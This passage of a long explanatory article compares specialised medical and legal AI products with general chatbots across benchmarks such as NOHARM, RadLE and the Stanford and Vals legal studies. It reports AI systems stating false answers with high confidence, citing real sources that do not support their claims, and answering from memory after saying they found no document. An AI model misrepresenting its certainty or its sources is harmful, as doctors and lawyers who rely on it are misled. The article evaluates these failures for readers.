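
OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. They have also published the questions, answers and ratings, which the NYU team had not fully done.

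The choice of raters is a more serious problem than the analysis. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. These users preferred its answers on accuracy by 34 points, and the others by 23, so familiarity may have inflated the result but can't explain most of it. The non-users who took part might still differ from those who ignored the email.

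### NOHARM: harmful advice and missing advice

The third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), examined how often following a system's advice could harm a patient. It comes from ARISE, a network of researchers mainly at Stanford and Harvard. The researchers started from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. The National Institutes of Health, Stanford and charitable foundations supported the work.

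The researchers rebuilt 100 of these cases with altered details so nobody could identify the patients. Eight general language models then proposed actions a doctor might take, both good and bad. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean that taking the action could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. An action counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

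In one published case, a patient had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The sample answer in ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* is to refer the patient urgently to an allergy specialist and hold the next dose until the specialist clears it. Suppose a second answer includes the referral but doesn't mention the next dose. Its recommendations are all correct, but a doctor who followed them literally could give the patient the drug again before the appointment. The table scores both answers using invented ratings, two extra actions and weights of 1, 5 and 25 for mild, moderate and severe harm.

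| Action | Rating | Weight | Fuller answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose until the allergist clears it | 9 | 25 | yes | no |
| Refer urgently to an allergist | 8 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explain which symptoms need emergency care | 8 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Order an unnecessary scan | 3 | 1 | yes | no |

Precision *P* is the weighted share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate. Recall *R* is the weighted share of all appropriate actions that the answer includes. The study's main score, F1, combines the two:

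$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The shorter answer has a precision of 1 but a recall of 10/35, or 0.29, so its F1 is 0.44. The fuller answer recommends an unnecessary scan, which lowers its precision to 35/36, but its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.99. Both answers might have received full marks on an exam question about the right referral.

In the July 2026 version of the study, the researchers tested 20 general and medical language models and four clinical products: LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. The clinical products gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models, according to Palmer. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

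These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as complete, which many doctors wouldn't. An oncologist who sends a patient to an allergist after a serious reaction would probably delay the next infusion without being told. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often scored an implied action as missing. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a general model may not treat as part of the question. The grader was a pair of Gemini models, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Any bias it had towards general models would have worked against the clinical products that won.

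The differences among the four clinical products weren't statistically significant, but the companies advertised them anyway. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that LiSA "ranks #1 again", with an F1 score of 86.15%. Mullie, who works for Doximity, wrote that the company's product had outperformed OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence (2026) cited a different part of the study, in which physicians could use any tool they liked, and announced that they had picked its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. That shows the product is popular, but not that it is safer.

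### What changed between the two versions of NOHARM

The first version, from December 2025, showed no clear advantage for clinical products. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists LiSA with the highest overall score at 62.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%, Glass Health at 59.0% and GPT-5 at 58.3%. PPC Land reports 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.9 for LiSA. The six best systems on this measure were statistically indistinguishable.

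The updated comparison added OpenEvidence and Doximity and replaced many of the old models with newer ones. The researchers also added ten variants of each case, such as one with an extra item of medical history that shouldn't affect the advice, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks. Every system did worse on the variants, but the clinical products' performance declined less than that of the general models. The researchers also replaced separate scores for safety, completeness and restraint with the single F1 score, and reported the share of cases with a severe error instead of the number of severe errors. LiSA's fall from 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases to 2.9% of cases therefore doesn't cleanly measure improvement, because a case with three severe errors counted three times under the old method and once under the new one.

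The companies also knew more about the test. The researchers had entered 100 cases by hand and sent each company its results before most of the companies gave them access through an API, a connection that lets software submit questions automatically. By then, the researchers had also published sample cases, the grading rubric and their code. To check whether any system had memorised the public cases, Wu and colleagues deliberately trained two models on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed this pattern.

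That is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a milder form of preparation. A company could read the rubric, see that omissions lose the most points and instruct its product to write fuller plans. This would raise scores on public and private cases alike, and might also help patients. The study offers some indirect evidence about such instructions. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations and gave an example improved the general models but made the clinical products worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the clinical products already contained carefully written instructions. These products stayed ahead of the four best general models under every prompt the team tried, so better prompting accounts for some of their lead but apparently not all.

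Clinical products may have overtaken general models between December and July, but the change in scoring could have produced part of this result. Nobody has rerun the old systems under the new scoring in a way that would separate these causes.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies had different questions, graders and criteria:

| | NYU Langone | Real-POCQi | NOHARM, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
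| Source of real questions | 100 queries to NYU's internal GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence | 100 consultations with Stanford specialists |
| Graders of those answers | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Language models, using physicians' ratings |
| Form of judgement | Points for each answer | Preference between two answers | Harm from wrong or missing actions |
| Clinical products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health |
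| Access to clinical products | By hand | API | API |
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical products |

Each of the first two studies probably favours the tool its questions were collected from, even if the questions are genuine. Doctors who have several tools send each question to the one they expect to handle it best. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose, but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion. If other doctors do the same, a sample from NYU's GPT will contain more questions that suit GPT, and a sample from OpenEvidence will contain more that suit literature search.

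The queries may also differ in length. Oermann said that NYU physicians tended to ask short questions and that those in the OpenEvidence study were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than a sentence.

The home advantage can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench. The NYU team used a panel of language models as graders, which scored OpenEvidence at least 14 points below every general model. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers and found OpenEvidence ahead on all five criteria, by 14 points on accuracy and 19 to 28 on the others. The two teams sampled the questions separately and measured different things, but a complete reversal on the same benchmark suggests that the grading mattered a great deal. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller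 on HealthBench than on its own users' queries, as a home advantage would predict, although the margins of error overlap.

Whether graders choose the answer they prefer or score answers against a rubric may matter more than whether the graders are physicians or language models. When Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, though not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. HealthBench instead scores answers against criteria written beforehand, and OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, may well have trained its models with such criteria in mind. In the NYU study, GPT-5.2 scored almost nine points higher on HealthBench than any other system, but it came second on both of the other tests.

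Differences between model versions explain less of the disagreement between the two studies. Feng and colleagues tested newer versions of GPT and Claude than the NYU team did, but both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. NYU's physicians rated Gemini 0.38 points above OpenEvidence, while the physicians in Feng's later study preferred OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence could have improved between the two studies, since the company updates its product without publishing version numbers.

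The method of access may have mattered too. The NYU team had to type every question into the clinical products and collect the answers by hand. In NOHARM, hand-collected results were worse than API results for every product tested both ways, although the hand-collected results were also about a month older. If timing doesn't fully explain the difference, the NYU study may have underestimated the clinical products' best performance but measured something closer to what a doctor sees on the screen.

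NOHARM has the most neutral source of questions because doctors wrote them for human specialists, not for either kind of AI. Its result favours the clinical products by a wide margin, but it applies to one kind of work, writing a full management plan for a puzzling but usually not urgent outpatient case. Quick look-ups and hospital emergencies are quite different. A fairer test of everyday use would collect doctors' questions before they choose a tool, then have specialists compare the answers.

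### What happens when doctors use the systems

All of these comparisons grade the system's answer, but the effect on the patient depends on what the doctor does with it. In a second part of the NOHARM study, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool they wanted. The order varied by physician.

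Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but they chose whether to use it, so differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap. Even with AI, physicians scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the chatbot per case and often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had included all of those recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers.

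So the best system on a benchmark may not be the one that helps doctors most, because a slightly weaker product whose advice they read and trust could lead to better plans than a stronger one they ignore. The trial doesn't show whether OpenEvidence or LiSA would have led to better plans than GPT-5.4, because it didn't assign physicians to a clinical product. It also scored plans on a rubric and didn't measure patients' health. Kucharski describes a study of nearly 1,500 real visits to clinics in Kenya, where clinicians ignored just over 60% of an AI tool's suggestions for editing their notes. When they did act on suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. Adding every recommendation to the plan, as in the NOHARM calculation, would be a risky policy for doctors who can't tell good advice from bad.

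### OpenEvidence's own models

In September 2026, OpenEvidence launched four medical models. The most capable, Darwin, answered all 660 questions correctly on a version of MedQA, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or two, five and six wrong answers. When scores are this close to the maximum, a perfect one is almost no evidence that a model is better at medicine. OpenEvidence had also called the benchmark contaminated three months earlier, and Nadler had told Palmer that the company would give researchers access only for tests without multiple-choice questions.

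OpenEvidence reports that Darwin also beat the three general models on NOHARM and two other benchmarks, which leave more room for differences to show. The company ran these tests itself, and it cautions that they measure a model working alone, whereas doctors use its product as an aid to their own judgement. Most doctors won't be using Darwin, which is available only to selected institutions and researchers. The new default for ordinary users is Osler, a faster model that answers in under five seconds. Two slower models search more thoroughly, one taking about 30 seconds and the other five minutes. Darwin's scores therefore don't measure the quality of the answers in the everyday product.

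## Medical images: purpose-built readers and general models

OpenEvidence and the chatbots it competes with all use language models, but in medical imaging the specialised system is often a different kind of program. A mammography reader, for example, analyses X-ray images of the breast for signs of cancer. It can't answer questions or take account of a patient's notes, but a randomised trial of about 106,000 women supports its use. The evidence on general models comes mostly from tests on stored images.

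### How a mammography reader works

The Swedish trial used Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, which passes many small filters over an image. The early filters respond to edges and bright dots, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a cluster of calcium specks or a mass with an irregular border.

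Developers typically train a network of this kind on mammograms whose outcome they know, because a biopsy confirmed the cancer or later examinations found none. Radiologists may also have outlined the tumours. For each image the network produces a probability *p* of cancer, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, usually

$$L = -[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

where *y* is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise. If the image shows a cancer, a *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a *p* of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

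Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. A high score is of little help if the marks direct the radiologist to the wrong place. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, therefore checked both the score and the marked locations on earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. One member of the team worked for ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara.

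*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) tested an AI reader that scores mammograms on a ten-point scale. The reader gave the top score to 880 of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 122 of 305 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. At a threshold that matched the first radiologist's specificity (the share of women without cancer correctly cleared), the AI reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 68.3%, against the radiologist's 68.6%.

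A general model that accepts images usually cuts a picture into patches, converts each patch into a vector and processes the vectors together with the words of the question. It can handle any part of the body, use the patient's history and compare possible diagnoses. But it generates its answer by predicting text, including any probabilities it gives. If it writes that a lump has an 80% chance of being malignant, its developer may never have checked such estimates against biopsies.

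### The Swedish trial

In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to traditional or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that the AI system, Transpara, scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could also use Transpara's marks.

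| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

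The trial tested whether AI-supported reading would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They were 12% less common with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test. But the interval includes 1, so the reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which with AI is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had been as common as in the other group, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. This matters because some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, yet they also raise sensitivity. The position paper argues that the benefit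 is probably real, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Any effect on deaths would take much longer to measure.

The trial therefore supports replacing the second radiologist in most examinations, with a human still reading every one. Other studies have tested mammography readers on their own. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one reader outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine datasets. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, from March 2026, reports that Google's reader had a higher sensitivity than the first radiologist on 115,973 British mammograms (54.1% against 43.7%) and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities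 are lower than in Sweden, probably in part because the follow-up lasted 39 months and included many cancers that appeared long after the screening.

### General models on difficult scans

The best-known radiology test for general models is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It has 50 difficult cases, each with one correct diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone, and gives half a point for a partly correct answer. In November 2025 the lab reran the test with a new Google model and published the result as *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

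| Reader | Tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the API | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web interface | November 2025 | 51% |
| Four radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

Google's score rose by more than 20 points in about three months. The comparison with radiologists is less reliable, because it included only four of them and the two who chose the cases picked conditions they had seen in their own work.

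By July 2026 the lab had a second version with 200 cases, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each reader states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns the full 10 points, a confident wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that got 120 cases right and 80 wrong, always with full confidence, would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in 50 of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 900 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

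The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists. So on difficult single cases, the best general models of mid-2026 named the disease almost as accurately as the radiologists, but they were worse at recognising when they might be wrong. Newer models have come out since.

GPT-5's reasoning in the 2025 test contained several kinds of error. One image showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In a shoulder case, it correctly noted that the collarbone was raised but diagnosed a dislocation of the wrong joint. In a chest X-ray, it described signs of over-inflated lungs but then concluded that the image was normal.

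Datta and colleagues consider missed findings especially common. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. Missed findings would explain the small gain, since a model can't reason about a swelling it hasn't detected.

### General models on mammograms

General models have done worse on mammograms than on written medicine. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (March 2026), Florea, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 95% on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, 44% on questions about brain tumours in MRI scans and 52% to 64% on mammography. Specialised mammography models exceed 80%, and the paper concludes that general models can't yet replace them in work that depends on fine visual detail. The scores come from studies with different samples,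 so the size of the gap is approximate.

The more recent *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, September 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark, the latest versions in early 2026, with three radiologists on mammograms from 179 women. The models read every mammogram twice, once unmarked and once with any lesion outlined by hand, while the radiologists worked without outlines.

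| Task, on ordinary mammograms | Models, no outline | Models, with outline | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or no biopsy | 64–71% | 61–75% | 85–90% |
| Malignant or benign, accuracy | 65–72% | 73–79% | 64–83% |
| Malignant or benign, AUC | 0.656–0.728 | 0.759–0.874 | 0.805–0.883 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

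The models' biopsy results are worse than they look, because a program that always recommended a biopsy would have scored 61%. According to the reference labels, 131 of the 215 breasts needed one. Gemini, when given the outlines, recommended a biopsy for 214 of the 215. Even the best model, Muse Spark with outlines, recommended one for 46 of the 84 breasts that didn't need it. Most of those 84 had a benign or probably benign finding, which makes them harder than typical screening images, but a screening programme couldn't function with anything like that rate of false alarms.

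Two other radiologists had set the reference labels for biopsy, so the radiologists being tested may have scored well partly because they shared the same conventions. For malignancy, the reference was a tissue examination or long-term follow-up, and the gap between the radiologists and the models was smaller. Contrast-enhanced images, which highlight areas with unusual blood supply, also helped the models. Their best accuracy on the biopsy decision rose to 83%, compared with 87% to 92% for the radiologists.

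### Where the remaining gap comes from

When people outlined the lesions for them, Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.874 and Muse Spark 0.834, and neither differed significantly from the radiologists. General models therefore seem much better at judging whether a lesion is malignant than at finding it, although an outline also shows the lesion's shape, which is itself evidence of malignancy. Purpose-built readers find and mark lesions, so a hospital might get more from combining the two kinds of system than from choosing between them. Abbasian and colleagues didn't test this combination, because their study included no purpose-built reader.

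Poor image quality could partly explain why models miss lesions. Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pillar-0*, criticise existing medical models for treating three-dimensional CT and MRI scans as low-quality flat slices and discarding greyscale differences. The mammogram study used compressed JPEG files instead of full-resolution originals. But the radiologists apparently worked from the same files and still did better, so compression alone can't explain the gap. A model may lose further detail if its software shrinks a large image before processing it.

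Training data is another likely cause. Public collections of scans contain many common conditions and few rare ones, and Datta and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung when the image showed something rarer. A model may also learn to answer from the wording of a question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. A control that received only text answered "yes" 176 times. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered 197 questions, all with "yes", so it would score highly on a test made up mostly of abnormal scans. Every system was less accurate than the radiologists, trailing one of them by 13 to 36 percentage points.

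Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is a separate weakness. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) measured it in a model that writes radiology reports. The base model's factual precision was 0.426 when it stated a confidence of at least 6 out of 10, and only 0.447 when it stated 10. After reinforcement learning aimed at calibration, these figures rose to 0.471 and 0.642, but the trained model gave the top score only 53 times, compared with 1,379 for the base model.

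Purpose-built readers need calibration as well. When researchers ran Google's mammography reader at 12 sites, they had to adjust its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones. This is a fairly simple fix if the scores still rank suspicious images above normal ones. It would have done little for the report-writing model before its extra training, because that model's confidence barely indicated whether it was right.

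### Radiology models between the two

Some developers train a single model on many kinds of scan, which gives it more breadth than a mammography reader and more medical images than a typical general model. Harrison.ai, a radiology company, released one for research in June 2026. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes its training in three stages:

1. The developers adapt a language model to radiology reports.
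2. They train the part that processes images on about 6 million pairs of images and reports. It learns to match each image with its own report and to reject similar but wrong ones.
3. They fine-tune the combined model on conversations about scans.

Training a model on scans and their written reports gets around the shortage of labels, because hospitals already hold a report for most scans and nobody has to outline tumours by hand. But the model can also learn to repeat the radiologists' oversights.

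Harrison.ai reports that its model was the only one it tested to pass a simulated part of the FRCR, the British qualifying exam for radiologists. Harrison.ai chose and graded the tests itself, so this result needs independent confirmation. In the CRASH Lab's July 2026 results, however, models trained specifically for medicine did much worse than the leading general ones and were often wrong with high confidence. As with adapted medical language models, the strength of the underlying model may matter more than the medical training.

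### Clearance for a defined purpose

Even a general model as accurate as Transpara couldn't simply replace it. In the United States and the European Union, software that a company markets for diagnosing disease from scans is a medical device, and the company has to state its intended use, such as marking suspicious areas on screening mammograms for a radiologist to review. For US clearance, the company normally has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The European CE mark requires clinical evidence for the stated purpose, risk management and a plan for monitoring the product in use. Transpara has both US clearance and the CE mark. Neither generally requires a randomised trial like the Swedish one, so on their own they are much weaker evidence of benefit than such a trial.

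US law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device regulation, provided the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a text-based clinical adviser can reach doctors more easily than a program that reads scans.

A chatbot that accepts any image and any question is hard to fit into this system because its developer can't measure error rates for an unlimited range of uses. Frequent updates make this harder. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a cleared reader. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). A hospital that uses the score to decide which scans get a second reader needs to know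 about such changes before installing an update.

A company could still build a mammography product on a general model and seek clearance for that one use. It would have to keep the model version fixed, define the output and collect evidence on the relevant patients, much as ScreenPoint does. Clearance does little to stop informal use. Datta and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees in 2025 and found that using consumer chatbots to discuss difficult scans was already widespread.

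## Legal research products against ChatGPT

Lawyers don't need a regulator's clearance to use a chatbot for research, but they are responsible for what they file in court. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up. Most concern people who represented themselves. Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris keeps the database behind this count (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI and contained no such mistakes.

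Companies that sell legal research products have presented their databases as the remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That can be true of a product that still gives bad advice, because the cases it links to may be real but irrelevant to the question.

### What legal research requires

To find out whether the cap in the supply contract holds, a lawyer must first find the governing authority, which is the statute or court decision that binds the court hearing the dispute. A decision from another state may be persuasive, but the court is free to ignore it. The lawyer must then check that the decision is still good law, since a higher court may have overruled it or the legislature may have changed the rule. The lawyer must also cite the decision for what the court held, which can be difficult to identify because a judgment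 also sets out the parties' arguments and rules that the court rejected.

An answer can be right while its citation is wrong. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and the authority is *Obergefell v. Hodges*. An answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would state the law correctly but cite a real case that doesn't support it. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, argues that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer who looks up an invented case discovers the problem at once, but has to read a real one to see that it is irrelevant.

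### Stanford's test of Lexis and Westlaw

The *Miranda* example comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues), the first systematic test of the big companies' AI legal research products. In spring 2024 the team, mostly from Stanford, put 202 questions to one product from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Some of the questions were bar-exam problems, some concerned points on which appeal courts disagree, and some had a false premise. For comparison, the team also tested GPT-4 without access to any documents.

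A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or was correct but cited nothing for its key claims. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
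| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law all hallucinated less than GPT-4, but Westlaw and Practical Law did so largely because they gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Practical Law and 47% for GPT-4. Practical Law searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which explains why it so often failed to give a complete answer.

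Westlaw's product appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing its row with GPT-4's comes closest to showing what a legal database added to a general model. Westlaw's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points lower than GPT-4's, but its rate of accurate answers was also 7 points lower. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 versions and instructions may have differed. Westlaw also gave the longest answers of the three legal products, at about 350 words, which left more room for errors.

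The products sometimes retrieved the wrong documents, which contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes in criminal law, Lexis relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. Finding the right documents can itself require legal reasoning. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, the real issue was negligence, but Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

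In other cases the documents were on the right subject but had no authority. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis stated a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was still valid but had only described the old standard.

Westlaw's most common problem was misreading, with errors of reasoning contributing to 61% of its hallucinations. Its answers stated the opposite of what several decisions held, and included a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

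Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the failure rates they measured don't estimate how often the products failed in everyday use. All of the products have since changed. LexisNexis now sells Lexis+ with Protégé, which since October 2026 has combined legal sources, court dockets, a firm's own documents and verification in one prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). The test's definition of a hallucination is still useful because it includes citing a real case that doesn't support the claim.

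### The Vals study of October 2025

GPT-4 had to answer the Stanford questions from memory. By 2025 ChatGPT could search the web, which made the comparison fairer. For *VLAIR*, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 questions about US law, one of which it later dropped because of an error. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

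Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied the questions and reference answers. The ten question types, which Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*, lists, ranged from confirming a definition to surveying the law of all 50 states. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two graders scored each answer on three criteria:

- accuracy, from 0 to 3 points, for a correct answer without errors or serious omissions
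- authoritativeness, from 0 to 3, for citing relevant and valid sources, including those in the reference answer
- appropriateness, from 0 to 2, for an answer clear enough to send to a colleague or client

Vals AI converted the points to percentages and combined them:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{authoritativeness} + 0.1 \times \text{appropriateness}$$

The three legal products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The other figures below come from LawSites, Legal Cheek and *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, except the lawyers' authoritativeness score, which is calculated from their other scores and the weights.

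| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal products, average | 80% | 76% | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% | 74% |
| Lawyers | 71% | about 69% | 60% | 69% |

An accuracy of 80% means an average of 2.4 points out of 3, not that four in five answers were fully correct, because an answer with minor errors still earned 2 points. Vals AI describes these as scores for questions the products were able to answer. Counsel Stack returned no answer to four questions and Midpage returned none to three.

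The legal products' overall lead comes almost entirely from citations. Their 6-point advantage in authoritativeness, weighted at 0.4, adds 2.4 points to that lead, and appropriateness adds another 0.3. The legal products and ChatGPT tied on accuracy. The heavy weight on citations is reasonable for lawyers who have to check every answer, because better sources save them time.

### Where each side did better

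ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten question types, less accurate on four and tied on one. The legal products had better citations on every type except questions about the latest guidance. They often search only their own databases, whereas ChatGPT could search the open web.

One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited only an article about them. None of the legal products found all the relevant laws, and none noticed that Colorado had just repealed its law. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, but ChatGPT's didn't fall. Fourteen questions are too few to show that ChatGPT is better at comparing jurisdictions.

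The legal products did better when the answer was in a particular official source. They all gave the correct 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, though some failed to cite the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes the limits. ChatGPT suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website.

ChatGPT also reported eight times that it couldn't find the right document, but it tended to answer from its training anyway and often earned partial credit. In practice, the lawyer gets a probable answer but still has to find the authority for it.

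The lawyers scored lower, often because their much shorter answers left out something in the reference answer. But they received fewer zeros than the AI products and did better on questions that depended on context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and got full marks, while the AI products either took it for a real estate question or missed the right provisions. Hurlburt considers most of the questions fairly simple, because they were direct and took the lawyers only about 25 minutes each.

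### The companies that stayed out

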